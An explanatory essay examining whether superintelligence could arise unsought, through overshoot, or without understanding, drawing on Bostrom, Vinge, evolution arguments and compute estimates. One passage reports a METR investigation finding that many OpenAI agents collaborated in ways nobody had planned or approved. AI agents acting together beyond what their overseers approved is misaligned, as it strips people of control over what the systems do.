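# Could superintelligence arise by accident, or must it be engineered from known principles?

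## What "accident" and "known principles" mean

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the idea, defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. No such machine exists yet, and people who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how one could come into being. Some think it could appear without anyone intending it, or without anyone understanding it. Others think that people can build it only on purpose, once they know the principles of intelligence, and that those principles are still unknown. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, "We have no idea how to create such machines."

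Part of this disagreement is about what the words mean. A machine can be an accident in at least three senses, and a person can understand how something works to very different depths. Two people can therefore give different answers to whether superintelligence "could happen by accident" even when they agree on what is likely to happen.

### Superintelligence and artificial general intelligence

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence has changed in wording. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as the later book, compared the machine with the best human brains. His earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* listed scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields in which the machine would have to outperform humans, and left open how it would be implemented. All these versions define superintelligence by performance alone.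 A machine discovered by accident would qualify as much as one derived from equations, so the definition does not settle whether superintelligence must be engineered from known principles.

Breadth matters as much as strength in defining superintelligence. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, but neither comes close to qualifying because each is superhuman in only one domain. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) exclude both for this reason in *From AGI to ASI*, a study from Google DeepMind. They also set a higher bar than Bostrom does, requiring a superintelligence to beat large groups of experts at virtually everything. They suggest comparing it with tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

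Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a more modest term than superintelligence, means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The choice of which human sets the standard is subjective. Genewein and colleagues use the median person on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult and scores ten equally weighted abilities taken from human intelligence testing, such as working memory and on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 57% on this scale in 2025, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects such definitions, arguing that human cognition is not general.

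The exact threshold matters less here than how uneven a machine's abilities are. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models already are. A company that aims for AGI is therefore trying to raise a machine's weakest abilities to the human level. By the time it succeeds, the machine's strongest abilities may be far above that level, and nobody knows how far. So the gap between aiming for AGI and getting superintelligence is narrower than the two definitions suggest.

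### How people make a modern AI model

Programmers write ordinary software line by line. If a delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, somebody wrote the instructions for tipping. To make a modern AI model, people instead write fairly short code for a network, an objective and an update rule. A computer then applies the rule an enormous number of times.

The network is a large formula made of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit combines the numbers it receives from the layer before and passes the result on. Adjustable values called parameters determine how strongly each number counts. The objective is a score for how wrong the network's output is. A language model, for instance, is usually first trained to predict the next fragment of a text, and the score measures how far off its prediction was. The update rule is gradient descent, which changes each parameter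 a little in the direction that lowers the error. Training is the whole process of automatic adjustment. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the parameters begin as small random values and an algorithm called backpropagation works out how the error would respond to a change in each of them.

A network with one parameter is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose it multiplies its input by *w*, and the data hold a single example, in which the input 2 should give the output 6. Let the error *C* be the square of the gap between the output and the right answer. The update rule is

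new *w* = old *w* − (step size) × (slope of *C* with respect to *w*).

If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2, the gap is 4 and the error is 16. The slope of the error there is −16, so with a step size of 0.05 the rule raises *w* by 0.8, to 1.8, and the error drops to 5.76. Another step takes *w* to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07. After enough steps *w* settles at 3, a value the programmer never entered.

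Anyone could have written the answer here by hand, but nobody could do that for a real model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026). A person writing down one parameter every second would need almost 89,000 years. The training data are on a similar scale. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller model, with 400 billion parameters, that its makers trained on 17 trillion tokens, or fragments of text.

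This first round, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts. In a second round, developers reward outputs that people prefer or that a program verifies as correct, as in mathematics and code. The rewards change the same parameters. As the error falls, the network acquires the features it uses to recognise a face or parse a sentence, and nobody writes them in at either stage.

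In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei writes that developers choose an AI system's basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, use nearly the same image in the heading "Grown, Not Crafted", which appears in the *Resources for Chapter 2* that accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

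The image is apt, but it can make the work sound passive. The makers of Trinity Large devised a new way of spreading work among the parts of their network, and they report a training run in which the error never jumped upwards. They carefully engineered the conditions under which the model learns, but those conditions leave much of what it learns undetermined. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) compares AI development to industrial chemical synthesis, except that nobody knows the exact properties of the product beforehand. One reason is that many settings of the parameters can fit the training data equally well. A richer version of the toy network, given only the fact that 2 should produce 6, might learn to multiply by 3 or to add 4. Both have zero error in training, but given the input 10, the first produces 30 and the second 14.

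### Three senses of accident

In the plainest sense, an accident is something nobody was trying to bring about. For example, people who cut across a lawn to reach a bus stop can wear a path into the grass without meaning to. Superintelligence would be *unsought* in this sense if it arose while nobody was trying to build any intelligent machine.

In *overshoot*, by contrast, somebody has a goal, but the result goes far beyond it. A gardener lights a pile of leaves, wanting a small fire, and the fire spreads and burns down the fence. A company would overshoot if it trained a model to be a somewhat better programming assistant and found that the model outperformed the company's own staff at everything.

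People can also get a result they wanted without being able to explain it. Parents who set out to raise a child who talks nearly always succeed, without knowing how grammar forms in a child's head. Similarly, a superintelligence would be *not understood* if its builders had set out to make one and could not say why it worked. Calling this an "accident" stretches the word somewhat, since the outcome surprises no one, even though nobody chose the mechanism. But people often mean this when they call modern AI accidental, and in this sense even a very large and determined project could produce an accident.

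Real cases may fall between these categories. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: more scale, a new technical paradigm, AI systems that improve AI systems, and large collectives of AI agents that can do more together than any member can alone. If thousands of firms each deployed such agents for their own commercial reasons, the firms would have chosen to deploy every agent, but the collective might have an ability that none of them had sought. It seems a matter of choice whether to call that ability unsought or a very diffuse overshoot.

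### Three grades of knowledge

"Known principles" can also be divided into grades. The lowest is a *working recipe*, which means knowing which steps produce a result without knowing why. Bakers raised bread for thousands of years before anyone knew about yeast cells. Amodei described something close to this in an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations. He recalled the discovery, around 2019 and 2020, that training relatively simple algorithms with more computation and data made AI systems better at all kinds of cognitive tasks. This had seemed very unlikely at the time.

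A *predictive law* lets people calculate some features of the result in advance. For example, a cook can use a recipe's roasting time per kilogram to work out when dinner will be ready without knowing what heat does to muscle fibre. In AI, scaling laws are predictive laws. They are empirical formulas for how a model's error falls as computation, data and parameters grow.

People have an *explanatory theory* when they know the mechanism well enough to derive the result from first principles. An optician can use the way glass bends light to calculate the curvature of a short-sighted customer's lens, even if nobody has ordered that prescription before.

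Understanding how a network is trained is also different from understanding what it has learned. Calculus explains completely why a small enough step of gradient descent lowers the error, but it explains almost nothing about what a network with trillions of parameters has learned by the end. Amodei makes a related point about economies, snowflakes and human evolution, which people understand in principle but not in detail. Someone who says AI rests on known principles and someone who says nobody understands it may both be right, if the first means the training and the second means the trained network.

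The grades also don't have to arrive in order. AIXI, a mathematical agent that Marcus Hutter defined, does as well as possible on average across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. Genewein and colleagues, Hutter among them, treat it as the theoretical limit of intelligence, though real computers can only approximate it. So we already have a theory of ideal intelligence but no recipe for building it, unlike bakers, who had a recipe before they had a theory.

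### Why "accidental" and "deliberate" are not opposites

What people were trying to build is a separate question from whether they had a theory of what they got. Any answer to one is compatible with any answer to the other.

| | No theory of the result | A theory of the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody sought it** | Grape juice turns to wine in a forgotten jar, before anyone knows of yeast | Walkers wear a path across a lawn |
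| **People aimed lower** | A medieval brewer wants a mild ale and gets a strong one | A gardener's leaf fire takes the fence |
| **People aimed at it** | A baker of the same period raises a loaf | An optician grinds a lens |

In its strongest form, the claim that superintelligence must be engineered from known principles means that superintelligence can only resemble the optician's lens. People who hold this view often have the atomic bomb in mind. Showing that any one of the other five boxes is a real possibility would refute it, and the baker's looks like the easiest to defend. A project can have a declared aim, a budget and thousands of staff who still lack a theory of what they are making. Today's language models came from projects of roughly this kind, though people disagree about how much theory their makers now have.

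Bostrom raised this possibility in The Conversation in 2014, well before those models existed. He compared several routes to machine intelligence by how much the builders would have to learn. He likened working everything out mathematically to sitting an exam honestly, and borrowing tricks from the brain to copying from a classmate. Borrowing from the brain and using brute computing force both had the drawback that they could succeed "with a less than full understanding of what is being built". Bostrom thought that massive hardware could to some extent replace mathematical insight. This was a conjecture, offered as a warning, and it does not show that copying or brute force can lead to superintelligence.

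### What hangs on the answer

A law against trying to build superintelligence would prevent little if superintelligence can arise unsought, or from a project that goes further than its builders intended, because those responsible would have been trying to do something else. Regulators would need to control the ingredients, such as very large training runs, whatever the builders said they wanted. The law would be much more effective if superintelligence can come only from a project that aims at it. It would also cover builders who want superintelligence but don't understand it. The remaining danger would come from such builders who broke the law or had permission to proceed, and couldn't predict how the machine would behave.

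## Could it arise with nobody trying to build it?

People who think superintelligence could arise without anyone trying to build it usually think of communication networks, because a network can grow enormous without an overall plan. The idea is older than the Internet. In Arthur C. Clarke's story "Dial F for Frankenstein", published in *Playboy* in January 1964, an AI arises from the connections of the world's telephone network. According to the SF Encyclopedia, Tim Berners-Lee has named the story as one of the inspirations for his World Wide Web.

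### Networks that "wake up"

The best-known serious version of this idea comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who suggested that large computer networks "and their associated users" might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity. This was one of four routes to greater-than-human intelligence listed in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. The other three were that researchers might develop superhuman computers, people might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman themselves, or biologists might improve the human intellect. Vinge said he would be surprised if none of the four had happened by 2030.

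The network route best fits the unsought sense, because engineers who lay cables and write email programs are trying to let people exchange messages. Vinge remarked that such work was already amplifying human intelligence, though it was "in most cases not even recognized for what it is by its developers". He also imagined AI researchers who were "just tweaking some parameters" when a model came to life, but that would be overshoot, since they would already have been working on AI.

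In the global brain hypothesis, as in Vinge's scenario, the network includes its users. Heylighen (2011), in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, describes a collectively intelligent network of the planet's people, their computers, their stores of knowledge and the links between them, which nobody controls. H. G. Wells used "world brain" in 1938 to mean a permanent world encyclopaedia, and the physicist Peter Russell coined "global brain" in 1982.

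Millions of people wrote Wikipedia together, which no single person could have done. But people supply the intelligence, and the network helps them combine it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) discusses better networks and organisations as a possible path to what he calls collective superintelligence. He points out that a group is limited by its members' abilities, by the time and effort that communication takes, and by the distortions that arise in any organisation. A network of people would therefore have to be much better than existing groups of experts to meet the definitions of superintelligence given earlier.

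It is much harder to believe that the Internet itself could become a mind. Bostrom calls this the "seemingly more fanciful idea" that it might become "a virtual skull housing an emerging unified super-intellect".

### The argument from size

The usual case for this idea has three steps:

1. Intelligence comes from many simple parts connected together, as in a brain.
2. Telephone and computer networks also have many simple parts connected together.
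3. So a large enough network may become intelligent.

Slate's *Could the Internet Ever “Wake Up”?* (2012) reports that the neuroscientist Christof Koch estimated the number of transistors in the Internet at about 10<sup>18</sup>, by multiplying several billion computers by the hundreds of millions of transistors in each. That is about a thousand times the number of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, in a human brain (about 10<sup>15</sup>). Koch thought that the Internet could in principle be conscious, and that it might already "feel like something" to be the Internet.

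Others counted people instead. Gottfried Mayer-Kress, who wrote *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network* (1995) with Barczys, argued that complex systems tend to jump to a new level of organisation once they have enough parts and the parts communicate fast enough. The brain was thought to have 10 billion neurons, and the Earth would soon have nearly 10 billion people. Heylighen, himself a leading advocate of the global brain, calls this only "a coarse analogy" and notes that the accepted figure for neurons is now about 100 billion.

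If transistors correspond to synapses, the network passed the brain in size long ago, but if people correspond to neurons, it is still more than ten times too small. The argument gives no reason to prefer either comparison or to think that either number matters.

Koch was also talking about consciousness, which is different from competence. A network might feel something and still be unable to prove a theorem or plan a journey, so even if Koch were right, it wouldn't follow that the Internet could become superintelligent.

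The telephone network is the standard counterexample. It has billions of switches and exchanges data at close to the speed of light, but *Excerpts from The Spike*, from Damien Broderick's book on accelerating technology, says it will never "wake up" on reaching some critical density. (Broderick thought that AI programs on very fast machines might wake up.) Someone could reply that the network is still too small, but unless they say what size would be enough, no network could ever count against the claim. They could also reply that its parts are connected in the wrong way. That seems right, but it means that size and connection alone are not enough.

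Before training, a neural network has the same parts and connections as it will have afterward, but its parameters are random and its output is gibberish. Training changes only the values of those parameters.

### Why a selecting process matters

Feedback makes it much easier to find good settings that would be hard to find by luck. Suppose a machine has 20 on-off switches and works only if every one is in the right position. Someone who sets them blindly has about a million combinations to try. But if a dial shows how many switches are right, they can flip one switch at a time and undo any flip that lowers the reading. After trying each switch once, they will have a working machine.

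The gap grows quickly with the number of switches. With 300 switches there are about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but a person with a dial needs only 300 trials. Real networks are easier to set correctly in one respect, because many different settings may work equally well, but they also have vastly more than 300 adjustable parts. In training, the error score serves as the dial, and in evolution, survival and reproduction do, but connecting more telephones adds switches without providing any such feedback.

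The sceptics Slate interviewed made much the same point about consciousness. The philosopher Daniel Dennett agreed with Koch that the Internet is "the right kind of stuff", but thought a network designed for other purposes was very unlikely to share enough of the brain's organisation. The physicist Sean Carroll said that natural selection had shaped real brains over millions of generations and that nothing comparable was "coaxing the Internet into consciousness". If anything, the objection is stronger for competence, because a competent system has to get particular things right.

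The neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski has argued that the Internet's growth looks more like biological evolution than engineering. In *The net is evolving a structure not unlike the human brain*, he notes that the Internet has grown far beyond what its inventors imagined, partly because it can keep choosing the best routes for the packets of data that make up a message. But this process selects for delivering packets, and getting better at that doesn't require understanding what is in them.

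Heylighen gives a better reply in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007). Ants leave scent on trails that lead to food, so more ants follow those trails and the useless ones fade. Similarly, when people find a good web page they link to it, which makes it easier for others to find. Google's PageRank algorithm uses these direct and indirect links to estimate how important each page is. Heylighen compares the process to learning in the brain, where successful use strengthens a connection and other connections weaken. With Johan Bollen, he designed rules that would strengthen the web's most-travelled paths and weaken the rest, though in 2007 nobody had applied them to the web as a whole.

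So the web does have a selecting process, and Carroll's objection is too sweeping. But this process can change very little. It promotes pages that people find useful, and Heylighen accepts that such feedback only recommends things that already exist. If a doctor uses a well-ranked list of articles to identify a rare disease, the doctor still makes the diagnosis. A narrow goal doesn't rule out intelligence, since language models begin by learning only to predict text. But training changes the calculations a model carries out, while a new link changes only where a reader is likely to go next. Heylighen also hoped that software agents would one day search the web and draw logical conclusions from it, but somebody would have to write those agents, presumably with the aim of making them intelligent.

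A more powerful selecting process could in principle start by itself. If programs spread across the Internet by copying themselves with small errors, the versions that copied themselves best would become more common without anyone intending it. This is probably the most defensible version of the claim that superintelligence could arise with nobody trying to build it. But computers copy files almost perfectly, and most random changes to a program break it. Such a process would also select for spreading, which bacteria do very well without much intelligence.

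### Many small improvements and one last piece

Bostrom considered the objection that engineers find machine intelligence hard enough to achieve when they are trying, so it is incredible that it would arise spontaneously on the Internet. He replied that the Internet need not become superintelligent "by mere happenstance". Many people could spend years improving it piece by piece, with better search and filtering, better data formats, more capable software agents and more efficient rules for how the agents interact. Eventually the web might have all the computing power and other resources needed for explosive growth "save for one crucial ingredient". Bostrom thought it "at least conceivable" that the system could "blaze up with superintelligence" once somebody added that ingredient.

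This version largely avoids the objection about selection, because engineers test their work, keep what performs well and discard the rest, so thousands of selection processes act on the parts. But it is more plausible only because so many people in it are trying to make software more intelligent. Even if none of them intended to create a superintelligence, it would still result from their deliberate work.

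Whether this counts as unsought depends on what people must have been trying to build. Nobody in Bostrom's scenario was trying to build the unified system. The person who adds the last piece might be working on something dull, such as a format for sharing files. But others had set out to build capable software agents, so some people were trying to build an intelligent machine. On the definition used here, the scenario is overshoot spread across many builders. Bostrom more or less grants this when he says the scenario "converges into another possible path to superintelligence", artificial general intelligence.

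The parts also seem unlikely to unite. Heylighen's 2011 review describes how biologists came to study the major transitions in evolution, such as the one from single cells to many-celled animals. These transitions are rare and difficult because a cooperating group needs ways to stop free riders from living off everyone else's efforts. The software on the Internet belongs to rivals. One company's shopping agent is designed to pay less while another company's pricing program is designed to charge more, and fraudsters run programs that prey on both. Heylighen believes shared rules and institutions can overcome such conflicts, but in 2007 he thought the Internet had grown too fast for these to develop. If they have to develop first, superintelligence looks less likely to emerge suddenly than through a slow merger that people would have time to notice.

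### Rarer routes

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tries to classify every way an AI system could become dangerous. He sorts the cases by cause and by whether they occur before or after deployment. People may make a system dangerous on purpose or by mistake, its surroundings may make it dangerous, or it may change itself. Most of these cases start with a system that somebody deliberately built, including those he attributes to mistakes. The exceptions are mainly cases he attributes to surroundings before deployment, where people obtain a complete AI from an unknown source.

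| Possible source | What people would be trying to do | Would the intelligence be unsought? |
|---|---|---|
| A signal from extraterrestrials that contains an AI | Find life elsewhere | By humans, yes, though its makers presumably wanted it |
| A search, random or systematic, through the space of possible minds | Find a mind | No |
| A computer copy of an animal's mind | Reproduce that mind | No, and anything far beyond the animal would be overshoot |
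| Inactive DNA, run as if it were computer code | Probably study the DNA | Yes |

Yampolskiy doesn't suggest that any of these is likely, and writes that advanced intelligent software will most likely be "directly designed or evolved". Software in an alien signal would still have been designed, but on another planet. Nobody would have been trying to build a mind found in DNA, but running it would take a kind of compiler (a program that turns code into something a computer can run) that doesn't exist. The DNA route also has the same problem as the telephone network. Evolution selects DNA for what it does in a living body, and inactive DNA does little or nothing there, so there is no obvious reason for it to encode a mind.

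### Unplanned behaviour

Yampolskiy also warned that a group of collaborating AI systems may become dangerous even if each member is safe. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for the evaluation group METR, found that large numbers of OpenAI's agents had worked together in ways that nobody had planned or approved.

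OpenAI built those agents on purpose and wanted them to be capable, but nobody planned how they would use their abilities. Intelligence that arose with nobody trying to build it would look more like a payment network that began to solve problems nobody had programmed or trained it to solve, and there seems to be no recorded case of that.

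## Does evolution show that understanding is unnecessary?

Human intelligence did arise with nobody trying to build it. Natural selection has no goals and no theory of the mind, yet over some 600 million years it turned simple nerve nets into brains that can do calculus. If a process that understands nothing could do that, perhaps people who understand very little can do it too. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

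1. Natural selection understands nothing.
2. Natural selection produced human intelligence.
3. So a process can produce intelligence without understanding it.
4. People can run a search that is at least as good at finding intelligence as natural selection was.
5. So people who don't understand intelligence can produce it in a machine.

Step 3 follows from the first two, which few scientists would dispute. That alone refutes the claim that intelligence can come only from someone who knows its principles. Most of the disagreement is about step 4, because natural selection acted on a planet full of animals for an enormous amount of time, possibly with a great deal of luck.

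### How its defenders put it

Yudkowsky (2006) compared AI research to natural selection in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Natural selection keeps chance mutations that help. Yudkowsky thought AI might come about through "a similar accretion of working algorithms", as researchers added one thing that worked to another without deeply understanding the whole. He offered this as one path to catastrophe and didn't estimate how likely it was. He saw more danger in researchers wrongly believing that their AI would be friendly than in the ignorance itself.

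The same chapter compares some early researchers' faith in neural networks to alchemy. These researchers expected layered networks trained by backpropagation to be intelligent but couldn't say why. Today's language models are layered networks trained by backpropagation, so the researchers were partly right.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers sets out the argument in two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. The second is that if evolution could do it, then we can produce human-level AI before long, by which he means within centuries. He concludes that we will, unless a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest stops us. He adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises to address the objection that evolution had supernatural help or extraordinary luck. Anyone who raises that objection then has to deny outright that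 evolution produced intelligence in that way. Chalmers claims only that the argument makes a reasonable first case. The *Introduction* to a collection of responses to Chalmers reports that the philosopher Arkady Plotnitsky was unconvinced that the argument shows AI will come soon.

Chalmers expects people to be much faster than evolution because they can use their intelligence. This is a reason to expect AI, but it doesn't show that people can build AI without understanding it, since they might use their intelligence to work out the principles first. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two arguments from evolution. The argument from problem difficulty is that a blind process solved the problem, so it can't be terribly hard, and engineers will probably solve it somehow. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that people can rerun the process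 by varying and selecting programs on fast enough computers. Only the second argument directly supports the idea that people could build intelligence without understanding it, because the first would be just as good if engineers had to discover a complete theory of intelligence along the way.

On the website of their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to argue that people could build a superhuman AI without understanding intelligence. They say that natural selection produced intelligence without any understanding of it, and that the recent progress in AI came from gradient descent, which doesn't require people to understand intelligence either. They allow that understanding might help in practice.

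Gradient descent strengthens the argument, because it is a search that people already know how to run. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that gradient descent and natural selection both "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior", though they also think the two differ. Gradient descent has the advantage that backpropagation works out a useful change for every parameter at once, whereas a creature's death or survival gives natural selection very little information about which genes were responsible. But natural selection could redesign the brain from scratch, while gradient descent can only adjust a network whose layout people have already chosen.

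### Was Earth just lucky?

People who ask how intelligence evolved will always find that it evolved on their own planet, however rarely that happens. Similarly, a journalist who interviews only lottery winners will find that everyone she meets has won, whatever the odds. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. In their example, human-level intelligence might eventually evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup>, and in both cases we would observe that it evolved on ours.

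Step 3 holds even if Earth was extremely lucky, because luck doesn't involve understanding. But step 4 would be in serious doubt, because nobody can run a search that needs 10<sup>1000</sup> planets.

Whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled question about probability. Suppose God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1000. You are one of these people. You know these rules, and you see that your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

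Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly selected from all the people who exist. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a one in a hundred chance of being there if it landed tails, so the chance of heads is 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, which exactly cancels the first effect and returns the chance of heads to one half.

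When Shulman and Bostrom apply the Self-Indication Assumption to evolution, it overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be vastly more observers like us. But the same assumption would make us certain that the universe contains infinitely many such observers, as long as we initially gave that idea any chance of being true. Many people will think this proves too much. If we use only the Self-Sampling Assumption, the fact that we evolved is not by itself evidence of how hard it was, and we have to look for other evidence.

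Some of that evidence comes from animals outside our line of descent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories and tool use, as did crows. One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. The selection effect guarantees that we will find intelligence among our ancestors, but we could have existed without clever octopuses. Their existence suggests that getting from simple nervous systems to fairly complex minds isn't exceptionally hard. It doesn't show how hard the steps were that octopuses, crows and humans share, such as the evolution of the first neurons, which happened only once. Nor does it show how hard it is to get from a crow's intelligence to a human's. No other species has taken that step,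 although humans may have prevented rivals from doing so.

The timing of evolution on Earth also suggests that intelligence required only a few hard steps, meaning steps so unlikely that each would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. If *n* such steps must happen in sequence, the chance of completing them all within a time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*<sup>*n*</sup>. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. Among planets where intelligence evolves within that 5.6 billion years, the share where it evolves as early as it did on Earth is therefore about (4.5/5.6)<sup>*n*</sup>. That share is about a fifth with seven hard steps, in line with the economist Robin Hanson's figure of 21%, but less than one in a billion with a hundred. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors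 split from those of chimpanzees.

A single step could still have been almost impossibly unlikely, and the implications for AI depend on which step it was. If it was the origin of life, engineers can skip it because they have computers and don't need cells, but if it was something about how neurons work together, they may have to get past it too. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution, but not severely, which seems about right.

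### What a rerun would cost

Even if Earth wasn't especially lucky, natural selection may have used far more computation than people can afford. The best-known estimate comes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy called *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). (TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world economy drastically.) Cotra tried to count the arithmetic operations that would match everything all animal brains did, from the first neurons to modern humans. The average ancestor was probably tiny, so Cotra assumed about 10<sup>21</sup> creatures alive at any time, each with the brain of a nematode worm performing about 10<sup>4</sup> operations per second. Together they performed 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second, and they kept this up for about 10<sup>16</sup> seconds:

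10<sup>25</sup> × 10<sup>16</sup> = 10<sup>41</sup> operations.

Suppose a company trains a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations. By Cotra's estimate, evolution used a million billion (10<sup>15</sup>) times as many, which works out to 10<sup>26</sup> operations about every ten seconds.

Other estimates give different ratios, all of them huge. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* suggests an upper bound of 1.79 × 10<sup>40</sup> operations. Shulman and Bostrom had earlier calculated that a computer would need to perform between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second to repeat a billion years of neural activity in one year. Multiplying those speeds by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup>, gives the totals below.

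| Estimate | Total operations | Compared with 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, highest | 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> times as many |
| Cotra, evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> times as many |
| *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor*, upper bound | 1.79 × 10<sup>40</sup> | 1.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> times as many |
| Shulman and Bostrom, lowest | 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> times as many |
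| Cotra, one human brain to age 32 | 10<sup>24</sup> | one hundredth as many |

Nobody has enough computing power to rerun evolution literally. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ordinary computers became ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that pace, faster hardware alone would take about a century to close a 10<sup>15</sup>-fold gap in computing power.

Evolution was very wasteful, though, if we think of it as a search for intelligence. Much of the selection was for other things, such as immune systems that could fight off evolving parasites, and the same lethal mutations kept occurring. Bigger brains also use more energy and take longer to mature, so natural selection often favoured stupider animals. A programmer could avoid much of this waste. Shulman and Bostrom thought that this might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10<sup>5</sup>, 10<sup>10</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup>,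 and saw no good way to tell which. But a programmer might also need extra computation to simulate a realistic world, which evolution already had.

Actual AI systems provide better evidence than these guesses. Cotra pointed out that AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, less than one second of evolution. If evolution were a fair guide to how much computation is needed, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish. The mismatch is even greater for today's language models. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so they benefit from brains that evolution had already produced. Developers can legitimately use this shortcut, but it means that training language models with relatively little computation doesn't show that evolution itself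 could have needed little.

Cotra thought it about 90% likely that the total computation done by evolution, or less, would be enough to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, but gave the evolution estimate only 10% of the weight in the final forecast. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, disputes how Cotra calculated evolution's total but agrees that a literal rerun of evolution would probably produce human-level intelligence, assuming Earth wasn't unusually lucky. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky thinks the computation needed for training lies between that of evolution and that of a human childhood. He may well be right, but on Cotra's numbers that range spans about seventeen powers of ten.

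### Engineers don't usually copy evolution

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks evolution is the wrong comparison. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he distinguishes between an outer algorithm, which searches, and an inner algorithm, which the search finds. When engineers train a program to play Pac-Man, the outer algorithm is the training procedure, and the inner algorithm is the trained network that looks at the screen and chooses moves. For humans, natural selection was the outer algorithm, and the brain runs the inner one.

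For AGI to come about as human intelligence did, Byrnes argues, three things would have to be true together:

- **Outer and inner algorithm:** people write an outer algorithm that searches automatically for an inner one.
- **Outer algorithm as lead designer:** the search does most of the real design work, and people are left wondering how the result operates.
- **Inner algorithm as the AGI:** the result can think and learn without the outer algorithm running. A person who hears a hard question doesn't have to produce several generations of descendants before answering it.

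Byrnes thinks AGI could easily have two of these features, but he doubts that it will have all three. He prefers to compare the genome with program code:

| In humans | In AI |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code that engineers write to train and run a model |
| Learning during a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained model |

Natural selection doesn't appear in this table. Engineers have taken over its job, and they write the code on purpose.

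Byrnes's first reason is historical. People who wanted to build machines with flapping wings studied how animals fly, learned some aerodynamics and tried things out, rather than breeding thousands of generations of machines. People also invented every well-known learning algorithm. Byrnes thinks this is because automatic search works best for programs that are very complicated but quick to run, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms tend to rest on a few simple principles, but a single run can take weeks. If every trial took months, programmers would look at what went wrong and think about how to fix it, rather than wait for an automatic search to improve the algorithm one step at a time.

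He also expects an algorithm found by blind search to run slowly. Suppose an AI needs to sort lists, and its designers don't know this. The search may find a way to sort them by multiplying large tables of numbers, because that is how the network computes. A programmer who knew the AI needed to sort lists would use the chip's ordinary instructions, which might be many thousands of times faster.

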